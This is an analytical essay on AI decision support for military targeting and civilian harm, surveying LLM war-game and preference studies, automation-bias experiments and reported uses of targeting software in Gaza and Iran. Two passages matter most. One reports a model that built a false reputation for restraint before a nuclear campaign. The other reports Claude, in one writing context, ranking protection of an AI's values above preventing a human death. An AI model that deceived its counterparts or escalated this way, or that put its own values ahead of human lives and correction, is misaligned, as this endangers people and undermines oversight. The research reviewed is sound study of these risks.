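Researchers have tested more recent models mainly on nuclear strategy. These tests address civilian harm less directly, although a decision to use nuclear weapons could cause more of it than any other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the players assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender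 to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one.

Across 21 games, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of the games it played, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a lesser action. The models de-escalated only by reducing violence, and never used any of the eight actions that involved a concession, from a minimal one up to surrender.

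GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games that would end on a fixed turn, it used them every time and won 75 percent. In one of these games, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Even without the accident, aiming only at military targets would not have made the campaign proportionate.

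The game's design probably caused part of this behaviour. Payne's briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and every game had a winner, so a player who wanted to win had little reason to concede anything. The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it too cautious.

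Models appear less aggressive when tested with single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios. It came from the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the US military. Each scenario asked what a state should do and offered a fixed set of answers. Varying the wording and the state in the main role produced 9,514 prompts. Every model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

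In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers involving the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, and repetition explains some of the difference between that result and its answers to single questions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9 percent chance on each turn gives roughly a 26 percent chance over a whole game. The remaining difference presumably comes from the game itself, where each side reacts to the other and the options get worse. This is a reason not to approve a model for a long operation on the basis of good answers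 to single questions.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were inconsistent. All five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed for 67 percent. Some variation was inevitable because the researchers used a setting that makes the models' answers partly random. A split might also be appropriate where neither option is better, as in the hard choices that Chang describes. But a commander who receives a single recommendation would not know that the same software might have recommended the opposite if asked again.

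Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A bias against North Korea could explain this, or the models may have been predicting what North Korea would do instead of recommending what it should do. Nuclear options might also be sound strategy for a weak and isolated state. Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design which differences between states are justified. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often, which one would expect from people too.

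Because their scenarios have no correct answers, Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options, varying which country is involved and checking whether the options leave out answers the models would otherwise give. The same advice would apply to a test with civilian deaths. A researcher could ask a model about the headquarters story many times, with expected deaths from 1 to 1,000, and check whether its verdict changes from "permissible" to "excessive" at about the same point each time.

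Fewer studies compare language models directly with people. Jensen and colleagues cite a war game by Lamparth and colleagues about a conflict between the United States and China, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts who played the same game. It compares their choices on escalation, not on civilian harm.

### Exchange rates between lives

DeWees and colleagues wanted to work out commanders' values by asking them to choose between hypothetical outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used this method on language models. They collected 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as saving people in a certain country or receiving a sum of money, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred.

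A model does not always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each preference as a probability. They gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistency, and chose the values that best fitted the answers:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If the values are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time, and as the gap grows, it picks the higher-valued one more often.

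To calculate exchange rates between lives, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of saving N people from a country is a × ln N + b, so each doubling of N adds the same amount. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of people from one whose rescue has the same value as rescuing one person from the other. For GPT-4o, they reported a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life.

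A moderate change in how often a model prefers one option can more than halve such a rate. In an invented example, suppose every σ is 1, a is 0.5 for both countries, and a model prefers saving one person from country X to saving one from country Y in 79 percent of trials. The gap in value is then about 1.15. Because 0.5 × ln 10 is also about 1.15, saving ten people from Y has the same estimated value as saving one from X. If rewording the question reduced the 79 percent to 69 percent, the gap would shrink to 0.7 and the rate would fall from ten to about four.

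*Utility Engineering* takes the results as evidence that language models form real value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger. The fitted values stayed stable when the questions were translated into other languages or rephrased. Coherence would be useful in a targeting system, since an incoherent one might rank the same strikes differently on different days. But coherence is not evidence that the values are good, since a model could be perfectly coherent while consistently counting one nation's civilians at a tenth of another's.

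Critics doubt that the exchange rates reflect stable preferences. When one critic reworded the original questions, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested the problem systematically. They had five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. They used 50 outcomes and collected 122,500 choices from each model.

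The broad order of values hardly changed across the five contexts. Models still ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But the exchange rates between outcomes varied. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The value of a human life in money varied by a factor of 1.89. The order of outcomes was also less stable for human lives than for most other subjects, which is a problem for using such values in war. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

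These figures compare the two most different contexts out of five, so they exaggerate how much a rate usually changes. The typical change between any two contexts was a factor of 1.55. None of the contexts was military. Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the model's values really change or it predicts what readers of a school essay expect. This distinction may not matter much to a commander, because the recommendation changes either way. In the earlier example of a rocket launcher worth 100 points, a model that subtracts 20 points per death allows up to five deaths. If another context raised the subtraction by a factor of 1.55, to 31 points, the model would allow only three.

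Another test of consistency is whether adding a clearly worse option changes the choice between the others. If a commander is deciding between holding fire and a strike that would kill two civilians, the option of hitting the same target in a way that kills four should make no difference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in economic choices, adding a plainly inferior option routinely changed the models' relative preference between the original two. If the same is true of strikes, whoever draws up the list of options has some influence over the recommendation, perhaps without knowing it.

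It is also unclear how much the fitted values influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models did work on behalf of outcomes they valued highly and outcomes they valued less. Judges who did not know which was which compared 8,400 pairs and found that the work for preferred outcomes was no better overall. This is weaker evidence against the fitted values than it looks, because a conscientious official also does equally good work for causes she likes and dislikes, and her preferences may still show when she has to choose between them.

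All these experiments measure the consistency of stated preferences. They would be more relevant to proportionality if the choices set civilian deaths against military gains, and more informative if researchers put the same choices to officers. The officers' judgments in Statman and colleagues' study were not stable either, and we do not know by what factor their limits would change if they encountered the headquarters scenario in a staff meeting one day and in a newspaper the next.

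### Matching a particular person's judgement

If a model's own values are unstable and there is no agreed set to replace them, developers could try to copy the values of a particular person. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took this approach in its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022. The programme concerns medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. DARPA chose triage because even experienced people do not agree on the right answers. Researchers try to identify the attributes, such as aversion to risk, that lead medics to make different decisions, and build software that can be adjusted to match a particular medic's attributes. They then test whether people are more willing to hand decisions over to software that decides as they would.

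This measures agreement with people, so it needs no answer key. But software may closely match a medic whose priorities are bad, and people may trust software because it shares their blind spots. Willingness to delegate is evidence of trust, but whether commanders trust machines too readily is a separate question.

Triage is also simpler than targeting in one respect. A medic compares patients, all of whom the medic is trying to save, while an officer must weigh harm to civilians against the value of a target. A close match on triage would therefore not show that software could copy an officer's judgement about civilian harm.

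For an attack, an army would first have to choose whom the software should match. Software fitted to an American officer would probably allow more civilian deaths than software fitted to an Israeli one, even if each matched its officer perfectly. The army could use a panel of officers instead. If their answers resembled those about the headquarters, it would then have to choose between the median limit of 50 deaths and the limit of 30 that three-quarters of the officers would accept, and it could not derive that choice from their answers.

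## Commanders advised by machines: arguments and experiments

An officer who does not want software to copy anyone's limit on civilian deaths could set the limit herself and use the machine for everything else. DeWees and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement, in which machines handle the options, outcomes and probabilities and commanders decide the value trade-offs. They think it is a mistake to ask whether people or algorithms should make life-and-death choices, because a choice has several steps and a machine may be better at some of them.

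### Who does which step

The argument for machines is clearest for estimating probabilities. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they remember examples, and they neglect the base rate, which is how often such events happen. Suppose a sensor detects 90 percent of missile launchers but also mistakes 10 percent of ordinary trucks for launchers. Many people would be 90 percent confident in an alarm. But if a district has 50 launchers and 950 trucks, the sensor will flag 45 launchers and 95 trucks, so only about a third of its alarms are right. DeWees and colleagues compare estimating probabilities to long division and would leave it to machines, with people making only small corrections, for example when they notice that the training data were unrepresentative.

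Commanders could enter their values before a battle, so that software could act at machine speed and subordinates could act when they could not reach a superior. Commanders would have to put uncomfortable judgements in writing. One might tell a pilot that she has a 12 percent chance of dying on a mission, but add, "I judge the value of the target to be worth the risk". If commanders refuse to do this, or let the software obscure the trade-offs, DeWees and colleagues expect the arrangement to fail.

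Listing the options may be harder to delegate to software than it seems. If the software omits the option of waiting until a school beside the target has closed for the day, a commander's high regard for the children's lives will not protect them. DeWees and colleagues want developers to show that the lists do not favour "wanton destruction", and they expect people to use their imagination to help generate options. But a commander in a hurry may not notice that an option is missing.

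### A duty to predict better

In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Joseph Chapa (2024) argues that armed forces have a moral duty to help commanders predict the results of their attacks. In his example, a commander believes that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B a hundred. The target is valuable enough to justify ten deaths but not a hundred, so the commander chooses A. But A kills a hundred, and B would have killed ten, for reasons that the available evidence did not reveal. The attack was disproportionate given the facts, even though the commander acted permissibly on the evidence.

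The commander could do nothing about this at the moment of decision, but the armed forces might have prevented it years earlier with better sensors, models or training. Chapa therefore places the duty on them. He uses the history of bombing to illustrate how far technology can reduce uncertainty. In the Second World War, half the bombs dropped by American bombers landed within about 1,200 feet of the aim point. Laser guidance cut that radius to about 25 feet during the war in Southeast Asia. Even an accurate strike can fail if the intelligence is wrong. In 1998, American cruise missiles hit their intended target in Khost, Afghanistan, but Osama bin Laden was in Kandahar.

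This duty gives armies a reason to use software that predicts harm better than their staffs do. It also restrains them, because deep learning, the method behind most current AI, can produce results that surprise even its developers. An army that gives commanders such a system must therefore make its workings easier to understand and teach them how it can fail. Chapa notes that a commander can use a laser-guided missile without understanding optics. But practice with a neural network does not necessarily reveal when it will go wrong. For example, a model trained on pictures of farmland may work in every exercise on farmland and then fail in a city.

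Chapa assumes that commanders who receive better predictions will make better decisions. Critics of decision-support systems doubt this, and some think even accurate predictions can do harm.

### How a number can change a judgement

Some lawyers warn of a "quantification fallacy", the belief that the moral and legal questions raised by an attack can be turned into quantities for a computer to process. During the Vietnam War, American analysts scored the government's control over rural hamlets, and the scores missed much of what was happening there. Estimates of collateral damage have gaps too, often leaving out secondary explosions and the slower effects of losing a water supply or a home. A commander who sees a precise figure may forget that it is incomplete.

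A complete figure could still mislead through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one is given. If the screen shows 12 expected deaths, the commander may ask whether 12 is acceptable before asking how to avoid them. The law requires her to take all feasible precautions, such as warning people or choosing a smaller weapon, and then to judge only the remaining harm. These critics fear that commanders will pay less attention to precautions if the software starts with an estimate of harm and gain, especially if it also speeds up the decision.

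DeWees and colleagues could reply that a commander trades lives against military gain whether or not she writes the trade-off down, and that other people can question it more easily if she does. Developers could also make the software list the harms it has not counted. People can also anchor a commander's judgement without a computer, as when a staff officer says "about a dozen".

These replies deal better with the gaps in the estimates than with anchoring, since a computer's estimate may carry more authority than an officer's guess. To reduce anchoring, an army could ask the commander to write down, before she sees the estimate, the most deaths she would accept. It could also test whether anchoring occurs by describing the same strike to two groups of officers, telling one to expect 5 deaths and the other 15, and asking both how many deaths the target would justify.

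### Advice about facts and advice about the law

A related legal objection is that decision-support systems displace the commander's own reasoning. It applies most directly to software that gives a verdict, such as "this strike is proportionate". Critics say that a trained model scores an attack by its resemblance to past data, whereas the proportionality rule requires someone to consider the particular attack and appreciate what the lives at stake are worth. In their view, the law requires this human judgement as well as an acceptable result, so a model would not satisfy it even if its verdicts always matched a good commander's.

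Software that only supplies information can displace the commander's reasoning too. Suppose ten men are standing near a warehouse, and the software labels eight of them as fighters because they are of military age and arrived together. If the commander accepts the labels, the expected civilian deaths fall from ten to two. The strike then looks proportionate largely because of the labels, even though she did the weighing herself.

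Under the arrangement that DeWees and colleagues propose, the software can either inform the commander or make a recommendation. It only informs her when it shows her the probabilities and she then makes the trade-off herself. If she has entered her values beforehand, it can rank the options itself and give her a recommendation.

Supporters can answer that commanders have always depended on information selected by other people, and that intelligence officers also make mistakes when they decide which men look like fighters. But a commander can ask an officer what he saw, which is why Chapa wants systems that people can understand. The claim that a model cannot consider a case on its own terms is weaker than it was a few years ago, and officers also rely on their memory of earlier cases. A language model can now read a long description of a single attack and discuss its details, although Jensen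 and colleagues found that models often change their answers when asked the same question again.

These answers do not refute the demand for a human decision, because that demand does not depend on how good the software is. But anyone who makes it must hold to it even if following the software's verdicts would lead to fewer civilian deaths, as Heller points out about other objections of principle.

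### Advice that nobody expected

Software might be most useful when it recommends something no commander would have thought of. Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance". His main example is the 2016 match in the board game Go between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where expert commentators thought no good player would. The program had estimated the chance of a human making that move at one in 10,000. Later commentary suggested that the move won the game.

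In simulated air combat, an AI beat human pilots 5–0, partly by firing while flying straight at them, which training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide.

Software at a headquarters might advise a commander to send a tank into a street where commanders would normally send infantry. From what she knows, the advice is a mistake, so she can't use that knowledge to check it and has to decide whether to trust the software or herself. Exercises with the software would help but could not fully settle the question, because a real enemy adapts in ways that no exercise reproduces. Following surprising advice also moves risk from some people to others, in this case perhaps from the infantry to the tank crew, and neither group may ever know why.

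Simpson nevertheless thinks that commanders may have a duty to follow such advice. He compares them with doctors who use diagnostic software. A patient may prefer a treatment that can be explained to a more effective one that can't, because the patient bears the risk. A commander's subordinates cannot make that choice, and she owes it to them not to expose them to unnecessary danger. If her armed forces know that the software's plans achieve more at less risk to soldiers and civilians, she should follow them. Much of the responsibility and praise then passes to whoever tested and authorised the system.

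Machine advice is harder to judge in war than in Go, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a program can play itself millions of times. AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so it would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow win over an 89 percent chance of a large one. Software that maximised only the chance of military success would accept any number of civilian deaths to raise that chance by one percentage point. People have to specify what else matters. If the software then recommends a surprising strike near a crowded market, the commander can't easily tell whether the strike has merits she missed or the software gives too little weight to the people in the market.

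Anthony Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (August 2026) made a similar point about plans in general. An army can check whether software has correctly identified a vehicle, and retrain the software if it has not. A plan is harder to check, even afterwards, because it can fail despite being the best one available, or succeed by luck. Besides asking whether the software is reliable, Pfaff would therefore ask whether commander, staff and software together notice what matters, interpret it sensibly and revise their view when events contradict it. This is a sensible test for a headquarters, but it is much harder to score than vehicle identification.

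By this reasoning, estimates of civilian harm are easier to trust than estimates of military advantage. Investigators can often count the dead after a strike and compare the total with the prediction, but nobody can observe how the campaign would have gone without the strike.

Pfaff also cites a paradox from John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Whether this is true depends on how many errors the software makes and how many of them people catch. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations a day. If ten are wrong and she catches eight, two errors get through. If better software makes only five errors, but she has relaxed and catches one, four get through, twice as many as before. If the software makes one error in 1,000 recommendations, even an officer who catches nothing lets through only one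 error every ten days. Moderately good software may therefore need more supervision than either bad or excellent software.

### Losing the habit of judgement

John Ringquist and David Thompson, who teach officers at the US Army's staff college, accept in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) that AI may improve decisions, but they worry about its effect on the people who use it. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well. Aristotle thought people acquire it by practice, as they become brave by doing brave things. An officer who repeatedly accepts a machine's answer forms a habit of not deliberating, and Ringquist and Thompson call the result moral deskilling.

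Their concern applies even if every recommendation is right. It matters in practice when the software fails or the enemy jams it, and an officer who has approved recommendations for two years has to plan an attack alone. She would also be less able to notice a bad recommendation while the software was working.

DeWees and colleagues have a partial answer, because their arrangement would give officers more practice at the moral part of the decision. Commanders would study decision science, work through hypothetical choices and state what they would sacrifice for what, which many officers now do rarely or never. But Aristotle's practical wisdom includes noticing that there is a choice to make, and an officer who only assigns values to options on a list gets no practice at that. The captain in Solis's case, for example, looked for other ways to get the occupants out of the building before he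 fired.

Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn planning both with and without AI, and to train specifically against relying on it too much. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure any loss of judgement among officers.

One experiment suggests that a machine's influence can last after people stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images in a medical-themed task, some of them with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In the last of three experiments, people who had received this help kept making the same mistakes after it ended. Their errors did not decline as they continued alone, and the errors spread to ambiguous images. These people had learned a bad rule from the machine, which is different from losing the ability to judge. But a commander who had learned from software that men who arrive together are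 fighters might still believe it after the army withdrew the software.

### Random advice about whom to kill

All these objections assume that people defer to machines more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in a simulated drone war.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of places, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which group was there. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, with equal probability. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and they did not learn during the task whether their answers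 were right.

| | 135 university participants | 423 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell only in the half of the rounds where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so the fall over all the rounds was smaller, at about 9 points in the first group and 12 in the second. That is still a large loss from advice that contained no information. Random agreement also raised participants' confidence in a repeated answer by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

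The robot's appearance hardly mattered. The university participants followed a life-sized robot's advice no more than a projected one's. Online participants changed their identification 67.9 percent of the time with a humanlike robot and 65.1 percent with a plain machine that gave its advice in a text box. Commanders are more likely to see a text box, so the text-box result is useful for predicting how they might behave.

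The participants may not have been foolish. They were unsure of their answers, with an average confidence of about 55 percent, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If someone who is right 65 percent of the time believes that an independent adviser is right 80 percent of the time, they should give the adviser about a 68 percent chance of being right when the two disagree, so changing the answer is reasonable. This robot was guessing, so its actual chance of being right in such a disagreement was 35 percent.

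So the participants' main mistake was to believe the robot was competent. It had told them it was fallible but not that its advice was useless, and without feedback they had little way to find out. An army could correct this mistake by giving officers the system's record, if that record came from conditions like their own. Holbrook and colleagues also did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their results cannot distinguish trust in machines from a willingness to take anyone's advice.

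### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that did include human advisers. The researchers asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets had ten seconds for each aircraft, or seven in the harder rounds, where part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, which they could follow or ignore. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

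The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They changed their answers after receiving advice 23 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the cadets. Both groups changed their answers most often when the adviser was an algorithm described as thoroughly tested, and least often when it was a human analyst still in testing.

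Since the advice was wrong about half the time, it must have contradicted people about half the time, however skilled they were. If people changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, the cadets did so in roughly 28 percent of disagreements and the public in 46 percent. Both figures are well below those of Holbrook and colleagues, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

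Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets trust algorithms more appropriately than other young people do, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The cadets' greater skill at the task could explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. People should defer to an adviser only if it is more accurate than they are, so the cadets had less reason to follow the algorithm and might have changed fewer answers even if both groups had trusted it equally.

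The groups differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public group. The cadets also knew more about AI, worried more about its dangers and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

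Knowledge of AI seems to matter, but a little may be worse than none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most knowledge. If officers follow the same pattern, a one-day course, which armies can easily provide, might make them overconfident, and Chapa's duty would require more thorough training.

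Too little trust in machines can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. Training that only taught officers to doubt machines would make such mistakes more likely.

### When the advice is moral

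The aircraft and drone experiments tested advice about facts. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, compared moral advice from a robot and a human in military decisions. Participants in both groups felt torn between reducing deaths and keeping to moral principles, but those with the robot often questioned its right to an opinion. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness. He only sees the end goal." Another thought it useful for intelligence but did not particularly trust its advice. Nobody in the robot group described following the robot's advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

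This is encouraging for DeWees and colleagues because it suggests that people want to make the value trade-off themselves, even when a machine could make it for them. But people are bad at identifying what influences them, so someone persuaded by the robot might also have described the reasons as their own.

Distrust of moral advice from machines would not have protected the ten men at the warehouse either. The software labelled eight of them as fighters and gave no moral advice, so a commander who would always reject a machine's valuation of a life might still have accepted the labels.

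### How far students and volunteers stand in for a staff

The cadets resemble future commanders more closely than online volunteers do, but they were about 22 years old and had never commanded a unit in war. Fewer than half of those invited took part. Each cadet worked alone, with seconds to decide and nothing at stake. A planned strike usually passes through several people, including intelligence analysts and often a lawyer, who may have hours to discuss it and may know how the software has performed before. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their own task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for studies of soldiers and police officers.

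Some of these differences should make a trained staff less likely to defer than the participants were, but others should make it more likely. Real software will be right far more often than a robot that guesses, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Tired officers under fire may also be glad to let a machine decide. The experiments show that deference can be strong and that it varies with skill and knowledge, but their percentages are not reliable estimates for a headquarters.

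The participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also did not have to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. Researchers could test that judgement with the headquarters scenario that Statman and colleagues used. Officers would write down how many civilian deaths they would accept. They would then be told that either software or a legal adviser had recommended a limit of 200, and could revise their answer. If the median rose from 50 to 120 after advice from software but only to 70 after advice from a legal adviser, that would strongly support the critics' fear that software displaces human judgement.

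Holbrook and colleagues suggest reducing deference by having people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or by having the machine give advice only on request. Similar measures worked in an experiment on planning healthy meals. In military use, these measures would slow decisions down, and armies buy these systems partly for speed. Deciding first may also not be enough. The participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments had already given an answer when the advice arrived, and many abandoned it. A commander could likewise abandon a limit on civilian deaths that she had written down beforehand.

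## Wartime records of numerical limits and AI targeting

Armed forces have also used numbers to guide decisions about killing in real wars, where trained officers applied them and mistakes harmed people. The evidence is weaker than in an experiment because most of it is secret and much of the rest comes from people with something to defend. It therefore matters whether a claim is an official finding, reporting based on often unnamed sources, or an unconfirmed allegation.

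The Vietnam War had no front line to push forward, so US Army commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, and an officer's career could depend on the count. In a survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, 61 percent of the American generals who replied thought units often inflated the counts. The 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,889 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta between December 1968 and May 1969, but it recovered only 748 weapons. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that the division's operation may have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

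A body count measures only the gain from fighting. If soldiers shot a farmer and recorded him as a guerrilla, a civilian's death counted as a military success.

### Limits on expected civilian deaths

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces also set a threshold for expected civilian deaths, which the military called a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If planners expected an air strike to kill more than 30 civilians, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve it. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them.

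The estimate comes from a five-level procedure set out in official US instructions. Analysts first check whether the target is valid and whether the weapon could harm civilians nearby. If it could, they look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack. They estimate deaths only if a serious risk remains, using tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building by day and by night. Suppose a bomb would kill everyone in the house next to the target, and the tables give 20 people by day and 40 at night. With a threshold of 30, the strike would need Rumsfeld's approval only at night.

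The thresholds varied with the war and the target. In 2013 President Obama required "near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt in strikes outside active war zones, effectively a threshold of zero. Peter Gersten, a general who helped run the air campaign against the Islamic State group, later said that the threshold was typically zero for a low-level commander but would have been 30 for someone like Osama bin Laden. In April 2016 *USA Today* reported, citing unnamed defence officials, that the military had begun to allow strikes in some areas that might kill up to ten civilians.

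A threshold determines who has to approve a strike, but it can't determine whether the harm is excessive because it doesn't depend on what the strike would achieve. With a threshold of ten, an officer could approve a strike that would probably kill eight civilians and one unimportant courier, even though that strike is probably disproportionate. The same officer would need higher approval for a strike that would kill 12 civilians but stop a missile from hitting a city, which is probably proportionate.

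Gersten's sliding scale is better because it allows more deaths for a more valuable target. But like Zając's price tags, it assigns a value to a class of targets and does not account for what an individual target is doing that day.

Thresholds also apply to one strike at a time. A hundred strikes with nine expected deaths each would add up to 900 expected deaths, and no senior officer would have to review any of the strikes. Staff may come to treat the limit as an allowance. Once they have brought the estimate down from 14 to nine, they have less reason to try to reduce it to two.

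We also do not know how to interpret the 50 approvals in 2003. Staff officers may have already dropped the worst proposals, or the defence secretary's approval may have been a formality.

### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, of how the Israeli army chose people to bomb in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a machine-learning system that scored residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people. The army denied most of their claims about Lavender. It had already publicised another system, the Gospel, which helps it find targets quickly.

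| The officers' allegation | The army's answer | What has come out since |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender listed suspected militants and was wrong about 10 percent of the time | The software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack | The army accepts that the tool exists but disputes how officers used it |
| Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man | Analysts must examine every target independently | The claim still rests on the officers' word |
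| Early in the war, a strike on a junior militant could kill 15 or 20 civilians, and a strike on a senior commander more than 100 | Officers assess the advantage and the civilian harm of each strike individually | Later reporting supports a limit of 20 |

The New York Times published that later reporting in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. It described an order of 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its strikes were lawful. The numerical limits are now much better supported than the claims about review times, although the evidence for them is still sourced reporting and not an official finding.

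If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and around 3,700 of the people on the list were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of people killed by mistake. Automation bias could also easily affect reviews this short.

All accounts agree that people chose the limits, but software that finds more targets increases the number of civilian deaths a given limit permits. If an army allows 20 civilian deaths per junior militant and can find 100 militants, it has accepted up to 2,000 civilian deaths. If software then finds 1,000 militants, the same limit permits 20,000. Killing the thousandth junior militant also probably brings less military advantage than killing the tenth.

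In August 2025 the *Guardian* and +972 reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted around 53,000 dead by then, so named fighters would be about 17 percent of the total. The army disputed the figures, and some of the other dead were presumably fighters whom the database did not name. Even if the percentage is roughly right, it doesn't show how many of the others died because Lavender had marked the wrong person, how many because the limits were high, and how many in strikes unrelated to either.

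### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program built by Palantir that ran Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic was then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven helped generate and prioritise targets. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

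The White House announced on 8 April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and claimed that all of them were legitimate. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that journalists had meanwhile reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and that critics blamed overreliance on AI. The pace of the campaign is weak evidence for that allegation. The strikes averaged about 342 targets a day, and ten minutes of review for each would take 57 hours of work a day, which about eight officers could share. Staff can also prepare files on fixed targets years before a war, but they then have to keep those files up to date.

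In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser then considers whether it is wise. Summers is more worried about the second question. A lawful strike may still split an alliance or turn local people against the forces that rely on them for intelligence. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, so the decision is poorly suited to automation, and the question is easy to skip when software supplies targets faster than advisers can discuss them.

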